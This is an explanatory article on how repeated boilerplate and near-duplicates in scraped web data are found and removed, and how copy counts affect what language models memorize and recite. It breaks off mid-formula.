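# How repeated boilerplate in scraped web data affects what language models memorize and how they behave

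## How web pages become training text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on trillions of words, mostly from web pages, by repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next word better. Besides their main content, web pages contain menus, licences, cookie notices, login prompts and copyright lines. Text like this, which recurs across many pages and contains little information about any one of them, is called boilerplate. People skip it, but models train on it, and a sentence that appears on a million pages can enter training a million times unless someone removes the copies.

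Models can recite some of this boilerplate word for word, and they occasionally produce a stock phrase that nobody asked for. Learning boilerplate may also use up capacity that could have gone to something more useful. How much this matters depends partly on how web pages become training text. It also depends on how memorization is defined, since two common definitions give opposite answers about whether a sentence with very many copies counts as memorized.

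### From shop page to tokens

Take an invented shop, Pike & Daughter, that sells kitchenware. With the code stripped out, one of its product pages reads:

```
Home | Kitchen | Garden | Sale | Log in | Basket (0)
We use cookies to improve your visit. By continuing to use this site you agree to our use of cookies.
Product: Arden kettle, 1.7 litres
Price: £34.99
Item number: 20417
Availability: In stock
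The lid sticks for the first week or so. Fill the kettle through the spout until the seal softens.
Add to basket
Customers also bought
© 2026 Pike & Daughter. All rights reserved.
```

Only the two sentences about the lid are fully content. Somebody wrote them about this kettle, and they make up about a quarter of the words. The four lines from "Product" to "Availability" come from a template. The shop's software prints the same labels on every product page and fills in the values from a database, so the label "Price:" is boilerplate, while "£34.99" gives a little information. Everything else is boilerplate, including the cookie notice, which came with the software and also appears on the sites of thousands of unrelated shops.

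A crawler is a program that copies web pages. It stores each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases its captures in periodic snapshots. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of that month. Compressed, the raw captures take up 84.78 tebibytes and the archive's own plain-text version takes up 5.84 tebibytes, about 7% as much.

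Text extraction turns the code into plain text. A crude extractor deletes the tags and keeps every string between them, so all ten lines of the kettle page would survive, perhaps with some stray program code. A more selective one looks for the main block of text and might keep only the product name and the advice about the lid. Extraction tools differ widely in how much of the surrounding text they keep.

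Filtering and deduplication (finding repeated text and removing or down-weighting the extra copies) come next, in an order that varies between datasets. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes one such pipeline, for an English dataset of three trillion tokens. Its web data came from 25 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. The pipeline compared paragraphs (text ending in a line break) within small groups of files from the same snapshot and deleted the repeated ones. This step removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. A language classifier also discarded pages that did not appear to be in English, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. Together, the two steps reduced the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

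Quality rules were applied next. One of them deletes any paragraph that does not end in punctuation. In test runs with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, Soldaini and colleagues found that this rule alone did better than the full set of rules they had borrowed it from. On the kettle page, it would remove the menu and "Add to basket", along with the price, but keep the cookie notice and the copyright line because they end in full stops. Whether the earlier comparison of paragraphs caught the notice depends on which other pages were in the same group of files, so a notice that occurs once in each of a thousand groups is kept a thousand times.

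A tokenizer cuts the remaining text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Dolma contained 3,059 billion tokens, about four fifths of them from Common Crawl. The model learns only from the sequence of tokens, which has no mark separating the advice about the lid from the notice above it.

### Four kinds of copy

Suppose the archive holds captures of the kettle page from June and July. If the page didn't change in between, they are exact duplicates, which are documents or passages that match character for character or token for token. If the price fell to £29.99 in July, they are near-duplicates, which match except for small changes. Many pages that share a template are also near-duplicates. For example, the page for the 1-litre kettle may differ from the page for the 1.7-litre one in half a dozen words.

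The same two-sentence cookie notice also appears on a florist's site that otherwise has nothing in common with Pike & Daughter's. This makes the notice a repeated passage, a string that recurs in documents that otherwise differ. A German translation of the advice about the lid is a semantic duplicate, which has the same meaning as the original in other words or another language.

Each kind of duplication needs its own detector. To find exact duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every document and looks for matches. Changing one digit in the price produces an entirely different hash, so near-duplicates need something like MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. Repeated passages need something like a suffix array, a sorted index that places repeated strings next to each other, though neither this nor MinHash would find the German translation.

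### Loss and perplexity

In training, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text. Let *q* be the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is −ln *q*, which is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. For a passage of *n* tokens one takes the average, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

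```
loss       = −(ln q1 + ln q2 + ... + ln qn) / n
perplexity = e^loss
```

The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| Tokens to predict | Probability of each | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "our use of cookies", after "you agree to" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| "lid sticks for the", after "The" | 0.20, 0.01, 0.05, 0.50 | 2.48 | 11.9 |

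A perplexity of 11.9 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among twelve equally likely tokens. On the cookie notice, it had almost no uncertainty. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce each passage word for word if it drew tokens at random according to those probabilities, which is 83% for the notice and 0.005% for the text about the lid.

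Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, and every copy of a text counts separately in that average. A low loss does not prove that a text was in the training data, however, because some sentences are easy to predict. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) looked up how often sentences occurred in the published training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and compared two models' losses on the same sentence to cancel out how easy it was to predict. At the levels of repetition found in ordinary text, exposure was only weakly related to loss, with a rank correlation near −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation.

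### Two definitions of memorization

The most widely used test of memorization is whether a model can continue a training passage. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* exactly when given *p*. The model must use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

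In their experiments, the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, about 25 words. Other studies use different lengths; *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), for example, prompts with 32 tokens and checks the next 32. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) showed that the length of the continuation matters a good deal. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles in its training data and from articles that postdate it. With a 10-token continuation, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages but also 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. False positives are presumably even more likely with short boilerplate than with Wikipedia prose, because a model that has read many cookie notices can guess the end of a new one.

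Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that a model reproduces more readily than comparable text from outside its training data and will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. Most papers still use the simpler test.

The other definition compares models instead of outputs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* as

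```
mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x
       − average accuracy on x of models trained without x
```

where accuracy is the share of tokens in *x* that a model's top guess gets right. To estimate it they trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, then, roughly 100 models had seen it and 300 had not. The cost of such experiments is the main reason why Carlini and colleagues preferred the extraction test for large models.

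If the cookie notice occurs in 100,000 documents, a model trained on all of them will very likely complete it when given its opening, so the notice is memorized by the first definition. For the second definition, removing one copy leaves 99,999 in place. Even in the sampling scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the training data of a model that lacked this copy would still include about 25,000 others. If the model's accuracy on the notice is 99% either way, the notice scores zero. The advice about the kettle lid occurs only once. If accuracy on it is 60% with the page and 35% without, it scores 0.25, even if no model can recite it.

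Measurements on real text show the same pattern. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Two templated stock-market pages that differed only in details such as the company, dates and prices scored about 0.036 each, while an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65.

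The counterfactual definition was designed to pick out rare details and ignore "common" memorization, so boilerplate is meant to score low even if the model has learned it. Another approach is to remove every copy at once. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) did this with strings from an artificial language in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. The model memorized the most frequent string first when judged by whether the loss fell below a fixed threshold, but last when judged against a model that had never seen the string. The frequent string followed patterns that many other strings shared, so a model could predict it fairly well without having seen it.

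Deleting every copy of one exact wording of a cookie notice still leaves thousands of variants. Cooper and colleagues object to the claim in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), arguing that such work overlooks near-duplicates left in the training data. The objection seems strong for boilerplate, because templates produce near-duplicates.

### How much repetition there is

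A single text can appear in a web dataset more than a million times. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) hashed the full text of every document in ten open datasets and counted the matches. In one of them, OSCAR, the most frequent document, an invitation to register before logging in, appeared 1,790,064 times, and another, which opens with a cookie notice, appeared 854,143 times. The five most frequent documents made up more than 1% of the dataset. Many of these texts were automatic replies from sites that had blocked the crawler.

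The table covers six of the ten datasets. "Documents with a copy" counts every document whose text is identical to another document's. "Surplus" counts the documents that would be removed by keeping only one copy of each text, calculated by subtraction from the published counts. The last column shows one of the ten most common ten-token sequences. Elazar and colleagues counted punctuation marks as tokens in these sequences.

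| Dataset | Documents | Documents with a copy | Surplus | A frequent ten-token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (cleaned English web pages) | 365 million | 0% | 0% | ". You can follow any responses to this entry through", 784,000 times |
| mC4-en (a later, larger relative of C4) | 3.9 billion | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | part of a file address at the shop platform Shopify, 183 million |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 432 million | 38% | 34% | "( Opens in new window ) Click to share on", 15.7 million |
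| The Pile (22 sources) | 211 million | 66% | 35% | ten hyphens, 3.64 billion |
| RedPajama (web pages, code, papers and other sources) | 930 million | 49% | 26% | ten full stops, 670 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 2.3 billion | 54% | 39% | a string containing "Price : 1 Credit", 437,000 |

These figures date from 2023 and describe public datasets of that time. Companies seldom disclose what their commercial models train on, so it is unclear whether the percentages apply to those models. The percentages also include repetition other than boilerplate. The Pile deliberately includes some sources more than once, Wikipedia three times, which explains most of its 66%. Captions are short, so they easily match ("Front Cover" occurs a million times in LAION-2B-en). OSCAR is the clearest case, since its most frequent documents are all website boilerplate.

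Other counts suggest the pattern is general. *The Pile* (2021) reports counts of 13-token sequences in Common Crawl. A line from standard forum software occurred about 180,000 times, and text from Amazon's affiliate advertising was also among the thousand most common sequences. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that phrases such as "read more" and "view map" were among the most common in most languages of a multilingual collection. In the collection's translated texts, the most common phrases for the languages with the most data came from hotels and legal notices.

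The count for C4 is zero because its makers had already removed exact duplicates, and hashing whole documents detects only exact duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found near-duplicates when they plotted document lengths and saw spikes where they expected a smooth curve. Some of the spikes were clusters of templated pages, including pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each with a different phone number.

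## C4 and the sentence repeated 61,036 times

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built in 2019 to train T5, a family of language models. They started with the plain-text version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) report that most of that text was gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages, and that they wrote rules to remove it. Two years later, another group at Google counted the copies that the rules had missed and trained models with and without them. They found the copies using suffix arrays and MinHash, two methods that builders of later web datasets also used.

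### The cleaning rules

Most of C4's rules work on single lines. They keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark, which removes most menus and buttons. They also remove any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages had a warning telling visitors to switch on JavaScript. Other rules discard whole pages, such as those containing a curly bracket (a sign of program code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of obscenities. A page is also discarded unless a language detector rates it at least 99% likely to be English.

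A revised text of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* lists another rule, for legal boilerplate, which deletes any line containing one of six stock phrases, including "privacy policy" and "use cookies". The revised text also requires at least three sentences per page and five words per line, while the other text requires five sentences and three words. C4's build code, which appears in the revision history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, contains the same six phrases, so the policy rule was evidently in use.

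The paper and the code differ on deduplication as well. In the paper, Raffel and colleagues discard all but one copy of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once. The code instead converts each line to lower case and hashes it, and if several pages contain the same line, keeps it on only one of them. It then drops any page left with too few sentences.

On the kettle page of the invented shop Pike & Daughter, these rules remove the menu, price and other template fields, which lack closing punctuation, and the cookie notice, which contains "use cookies". The copyright line passes the line rules, but it is the same throughout the shop, so only one page keeps it. Unless that is the kettle page, only the two sentences about the lid remain. That is below the minimum under either version of the rules, so the whole page is removed.

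Overall, cleaning reduced the English text from 2.3 terabytes to 305 gigabytes.

### What got through

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage repeated 61,036 times in C4's training data. The passage is clumsy advice on wedding decoration, apparently generated from a template. It starts mid-sentence with "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements", and its second sentence begins "We'd be honored if you can apply some or all of these design".

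The passage contains none of the six policy phrases and ends in an exclamation mark. Its lower-case opening suggests that the words just before it varied from page to page. If so, each page had a slightly different line with a different hash, and the deduplication code did not detect the repetition. The paper's three-sentence rule would probably have missed it too, because the passage consists of one full sentence and the end of another.

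The same passage occurs 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set, the pages held back to test a model on text it has not trained on. This ratio is consistent with the build code, which hashes each page's address and sends about one page in a thousand to the validation set. Because the split doesn't depend on what the pages contain, a text with tens of thousands of copies ends up in both sets, and the model is tested on sentences it was trained on.

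Other surviving passages included one from sites offering desktop wallpaper (40,340 copies), a repair service's instructions for returning goods (5,900) and text from estate agents (5,358). A florist's text about get-well flowers had 479 copies, and an emergency plumber's advertisement had 56.

A second kind of near-duplicate remained in C4 even though the copies shared no long passage. One page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel, and another used almost the same wording for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. The second page had "USA" in place of "Canada", "April 2019" in place of "May 2019", and seven flights a week instead of six. Any method that looks for identical lines will miss templated pages like these. Lee and colleagues observed that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 followed this pattern, with only the dates and the names of places, businesses or products changed.

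### Suffix arrays

To find passages like the wedding advice, a program has to locate every string that occurs more than once in the dataset, without knowing what the string is or where it begins. Comparing every pair of C4's 365 million documents would take about 67 quadrillion comparisons, which a suffix array avoids by sorting the text's suffixes.

A suffix is everything from a given position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six of them. Sorting them alphabetically and noting where each one starts gives the suffix array, which for "banana" is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

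| Starts at letter | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
| 3 | nana | 2 |

Alphabetical order puts suffixes that begin with the same letters next to each other, so a single pass comparing each row with the one above finds every repeat. The longest repeat here is "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4.

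Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of C4 into one sequence and built a suffix array from it. They split the sequence into parts, sorted the suffixes of each part separately and merged the results. This took under twelve hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and finding and deleting the repeats took less than another hour. The finished array was 1.5 terabytes, over four times the size of the text.

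The method needs a minimum match length because short strings recur in all writing. Matches of fewer than ten tokens were common in all the datasets the researchers examined. They checked matches at 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled the minimum to 50 to be safe. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the method cuts it from one and leaves the rest of that document in place.

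The wedding passage is long enough to qualify for removal, but much ordinary boilerplate is too short. Pike & Daughter's cookie notice has 20 words, so it would stay in the data wherever the text around it varies. The two flight advertisements would also stay, because the longest run of text they share is 13 words.

### MinHash

MinHash deals with whole documents and tolerates small differences between them. The computer scientist Andrei Broder published it in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to keep duplicate pages out of its results. The version that Lee and colleagues ran on C4 first breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. How alike two documents are is then a matter of how many runs they share:

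```
Jaccard similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either document
```

For example, "Fill the kettle through the spout until the seal softens" has ten words and so contains six five-word runs. Changing "seal" to "lid" alters two of them. The two versions share four of their eight distinct runs, so the similarity is 0.5. Changing one word can alter up to five runs, so this measure is strict for short texts.

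Computing it for every pair of documents would again take too long, so each document gets a compact signature. A hash function assigns every run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, because every run found in either document is equally likely to have the lowest number of all, and the two results match only if that run is in both. Lee and colleagues repeated this with 9,000 different hash functions, so a signature is a list of 9,000 numbers.

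The next step, called banding, picks out the pairs worth checking. It cuts each signature into 450 bands of 20 numbers and treats two documents as a possible match if at least one band is identical in both. For a pair with Jaccard similarity *s*, a given band agrees in all 20 places with probability *s*^20. The probability that at least one of the 450 does so is

```
P(possible match) = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450
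```

| Similarity *s* | One given band agrees | At least one of 450 agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.15% | 99.5% |

The method almost never flags a pair that shares half its runs, but almost always flags one that shares 80%. The number of bands determines the point at which the chance of being flagged rises sharply. Lee and colleagues also tried 40 bands of 20, which would give a pair sharing 80% of its runs only a 37% chance of being flagged, and a pair sharing 90% a 99% chance.

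Because hashing produces some false alarms, the program then compares the possible matches directly. It first computes the actual Jaccard similarity, which must be above 0.8. It then computes edit similarity, which also has to exceed 0.8:

```
edit similarity = 1 − (insertions, deletions and substitutions needed) / length of the longer document
```

Finally, it links every pair that passes and groups the linked documents into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one cluster, even if A and C are less alike. Deduplication keeps one document from each cluster.

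Lee and colleagues give the two flight advertisements as an example of what this method catches. Nine word edits turn one into the other, and the longer version has 47 words, so their edit similarity is 0.81. The method suits such pages because it compares whole documents, so a few changed fields do not prevent a match as they would in a search for one long identical run.

The published settings do not fully explain this match, however. As printed, the two advertisements share only 19 of 66 five-word runs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29, and at that level the formula gives them a less than one in a hundred million chance of coming up as a possible match. Clustering may have joined them through intermediate advertisements. An advertisement that differed from the Halifax page only in the month would have a similarity of about 0.79 to it and a 98% chance of coming up as a possible match. But even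 0.79 is just under the stated cutoff, so the program may have been less strict than described.

Lee and colleagues list pairs of templated pages with an edit similarity right at the 0.8 cutoff, which are about as different as two pages can be and still match. They include parking offers for two restaurants and price comparisons for two hospitals, one for a breast ultrasound and the other for a surgical procedure. Pages from the same kind of template with longer variable parts would fall below the cutoff and stay in the data.

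### How much the two methods found

Besides C4, Lee and colleagues examined a collection of news articles (RealNews), a benchmark of single sentences from news (LM1B) and English Wikipedia (Wiki-40B). The last column of the table gives the share of validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training data.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents (MinHash) | Tokens in repeated passages (suffix array) | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in training |
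|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

The figure of 3.04% may be slightly low. Lee and colleagues report that C4 had 364.87 million documents before MinHash and 350.48 million after, a drop of 3.9%. The same counts imply that the removed documents averaged about 250 tokens, roughly half the average for C4, as one might expect of templated pages with little content.

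Most near-duplicate clusters in C4 (1.8 million) were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each, and the largest had 250,933. Sites whose pages were all near-duplicates tended to be shops selling many similar products.

The suffix array found a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens in 77% of the documents that MinHash removed from C4. The other 23%, like the flight advertisements, had no such passage. In LM1B the suffix array found little, because 90% of the entries are shorter than 50 tokens and could not match even if they were identical.

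Only some of the duplicated text is boilerplate. In the two news datasets, many near-duplicates were the same article published on several sites. One such article began with the place name "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and a news agency's initials in another. The Wikipedia duplicates were mostly automatically generated pages, such as results of sports matches. Templates and advertisements dominate the near-duplicates in C4, the dataset used in the training experiments.

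### Models trained with and without the copies

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One used the original C4, another used C4 without the near-duplicate documents found by MinHash, and the third used C4 without the repeated passages found with a suffix array. Each model was trained on its data for about two passes. These models are very small by 2026 standards, and the percentages are now of historical interest. The comparison is still informative because the models differed mainly in whether their training data contained the duplicates.

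Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 unprompted texts of up to 512 tokens from each model, choosing each token at random from the model's 50 most likely candidates. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a run of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word in the training data. They also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of various documents. The table shows the share of copied tokens after one epoch (one pass through the data).

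| Prompt | Original C4 | Without near-duplicate documents | Without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.926% | 0.189% | 0.138% |
| Training document with near-duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without near-duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Validation document with a near-duplicate in training | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation document without near-duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

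Without a prompt, either kind of deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more. After a second epoch, the copied share was 1.571% for the original model and 0.264% and 0.168% for the two deduplicated ones. Copying had risen a little in the deduplicated models, which had now seen everything twice, and fallen in the original. With only one model of each kind, changes this small between epochs could be chance.

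The prompted results are better evidence that repetition was the cause. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced copying more than tenfold for prompts from documents that originally had duplicates. For prompts from training documents without duplicates, the copying rate was 0.42% in both models. If the model had simply become worse at reciting, for example because it had less data, copying should have fallen for both kinds of prompts.

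Even after deduplication, prompts from duplicated documents produced more copying than other prompts. Lee and colleagues infer that stricter deduplication may be necessary. Another possible explanation is that templated text is easier to complete, whether or not the model has memorized a particular copy. The 50-token test cannot distinguish memorization from this predictability, although a match that long is harder to produce by guesswork than a short one.

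Most of what the original model copied without a prompt was advertising. One passage, from a contractor's sales text, included a telephone number and occurred 5,497 times in C4. Another praised the fishing lakes at a holiday park and had 571 copies. A few examples had hardly any exact copies, and one, a list of Indian cities where a product was available, occurred only once in that form. Having many copies makes text much more likely to be recited, but this model occasionally recited text that had no other copies or only slightly different ones.

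Lee and colleagues treated all copying as a problem, whether the text was private information or a stock phrase, though they describe much of it as fairly innocuous. So the main problem with boilerplate in this part of the experiment is output that turns into an unrequested advertisement.

### Perplexity and leaked tests

Removing text did not make the models worse at predicting language in this experiment. All three models had similar perplexity on C4 validation documents with no near-duplicates. On validation documents with a near-duplicate in the original training data, the two models trained on deduplicated data had clearly higher perplexity, as expected, because only the model trained on the original data had seen those copies.

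The Wikipedia text in Wiki-40B gives a fairer comparison because none of the models had trained on it. The model trained without repeated passages had a perplexity almost three points lower on this text than the model trained on the original C4. Lee and colleagues also trained smaller, 110-million-parameter models three times each from different random starting points, and these runs varied by about one point. The improvement is larger than that variation, though it comes from a single large model. The model trained without repeated passages also had slightly less training text.

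Running MinHash over C4 to find near-duplicate documents took about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, far less than the estimated 5,860 kilowatt-hours needed to train one of the large models. Dropping those documents also shortened training from about 131 hours to 126.

Overlap between training and validation data also affects published results. Lee and colleagues tested Transformer-XL, a released model trained on LM1B. Its perplexity was 21.77 on the whole validation set, but 10.11 on sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.58 on the rest. The overall score therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was on new text. The effect was smaller for GROVER-XL, a model trained on RealNews, which scored 9.15 overall and 9.45 on articles without near-duplicates. When Lee and colleagues deduplicated the datasets, they kept the copy in the validation or test set and deleted the one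 in the training set, so that the overlap would not affect future scores.

Released models also copied text from their training data. In about 200,000 texts generated by GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, more than 5% of the tokens were part of 50-token runs that appear in its training data, the Pile. The Pile repeats some sources on purpose, so boilerplate may not be the main reason for the copying.

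### Losing the credit line

Lee and colleagues did not test for harm from deduplication, but they describe a possible one. Text that credits an author or source often recurs in many documents, while the material it refers to may occur only once. The suffix-array method would then delete the credit and keep the material, so a model could learn the material without learning its source.

The passages it flagged in C4 show that this could happen. One was a short biography of a self-help author, which occurred five times. Another, with 48 copies, was an instruction to ask the owner's permission before using a site's images for anything beyond free or educational purposes. Both are boilerplate, but they contain information about whose work it is. MinHash carries less of this risk because it removes whole documents, so the copy that remains keeps its credit line.

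## How memorization grows with exact and altered copies

Lee and colleagues trained models with and without duplicates and showed that copies cause recitation, but not how many copies it takes. To study that, some researchers count the copies of passages already in a training set and test which passages the finished model can recite. Others insert texts a chosen number of times before training. Both methods show that memorization grows with the number of copies and that larger models memorize text after fewer copies. Copies with a few changed words also increase memorization, which matters for templated pages because they differ from one another in just this way.

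### Counting copies in the Pile

The best-known measurements come from Carlini and colleagues, who in 2022 tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training data, the Pile. Because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated passages, they counted copies with a suffix array and drew 1,000 passages from each of many narrow bands of copy counts, such as six to eight or 724 to 861. They did this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages. Each model received all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had to supply those 50 tokens exactly.

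Each tenfold increase in the number of copies, whether from 5 to 50 or from 50 to 500, added about the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that the models completed. The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, with the largest model completing 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

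These percentages are high because the sample overrepresents repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a separate, uniformly random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

Some completions could have been good guesses. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model family trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. It mostly succeeded on number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens and common phrases. Some boilerplate presumably counts as common phrases, but the researchers did not separate it from other repeated text.

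An outsider would seldom have hundreds of tokens of the original to use as a prompt. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) instead measured how often models produce training passages in freely generated text. Models produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

This rise is far steeper than the one in GPT-Neo, but the two results are compatible. Because token probabilities multiply, making each of 50 tokens 15% more likely makes the whole passage about 1,000 times as likely. The GPT-Neo test records only whether the model's most probable token is correct at every step, and the share of passages that pass cannot exceed 100%.

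Kandpal and colleagues studied attacks that generate large amounts of text from a model and use statistical tests to pick out what it has memorized. Those tests did little better than chance on passages that occurred once in the training data. The attacks were also much less successful against models trained on deduplicated data. A phone number in the footer of every page on a site is therefore more exposed to these attacks than one mentioned once in a forum post.

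A weakness of studies of naturally occurring copies is that nobody assigned the copies at random. A text that recurs thousands of times may also be simpler than other texts and have many near-duplicates. For *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) drew 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile and searched for versions with a few tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one version that differed in four tokens or fewer, and about 10% had more such versions than exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that occurred at least twice. Some of the memorization attributed to exact copies in the GPT-Neo curve may therefore have come from altered ones.

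### Copies inserted on purpose

Random insertion avoids this problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in a small set of added texts. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered, deduplicated web pages. The added texts included book passages, Wikipedia passages, court cases, chats, exam questions and invented biographies. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the added texts, so that the counts would be accurate. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

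Most of these texts are ordinary documents, but many of the biographies resemble templated pages. The researchers made these biographies by inserting nine details, such as a birthplace and an email address, into the same template, which produced sentences like "Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona."

The table shows how well a membership inference test works on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The test predicts whether a text was in the training data, here from the model's loss. Each number is an AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen inserted text as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

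| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Templated biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy left almost no detectable trace, while 64 copies made detection nearly certain. The left-out biographies use the same template as the inserted ones, so the middle column reflects only the details of particular people. The model had many chances to learn the template from the other biographies. Detection may be easier for biographies than for books because biographies are so alike that a small drop in loss stands out.

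A model can recognize a text after fewer copies than it needs to recite it. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on Wikipedia passages clearly differed at 4 copies, but verbatim continuation only began to differ at 16. At 16 copies, the same model could also pick out a missing detail of a biography with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones on all the tests.

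Both 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same inserted texts, repeated the same number of times, but on nearly every test memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the model with the larger training set, 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with larger training sets.

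Diluting repeated text with more data reduces memorization if the number of copies stays fixed, as it might for a leaked password. It should help much less with boilerplate, because a crawl of five times as many pages will probably contain about five times as many copies of a common cookie notice, so the notice's relative frequency stays about the same.

The timing of the copies matters for a similar reason. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model no longer showed memorization of them. A model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw them throughout training. Developers could therefore put sensitive documents early in training, but this is hard to do with boilerplate because it is scattered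 through the whole dataset.

### What an altered copy is worth

Hubble's counts refer to exact copies. To study the effect of altered copies, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, used a language model to write 200 new passages of 100 tokens each. They inserted about half of them into public-domain books and held back the rest. Each inserted passage appeared ten times in its book, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained an existing model on the books for one pass and tested how well its outputs distinguished the inserted originals from the held-back passages.

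They repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies, which gave them a scale for comparison. From this scale they read off *ν*, the number of exact copies that would have produced the same test result as the altered set. The value of one altered copy is then

```
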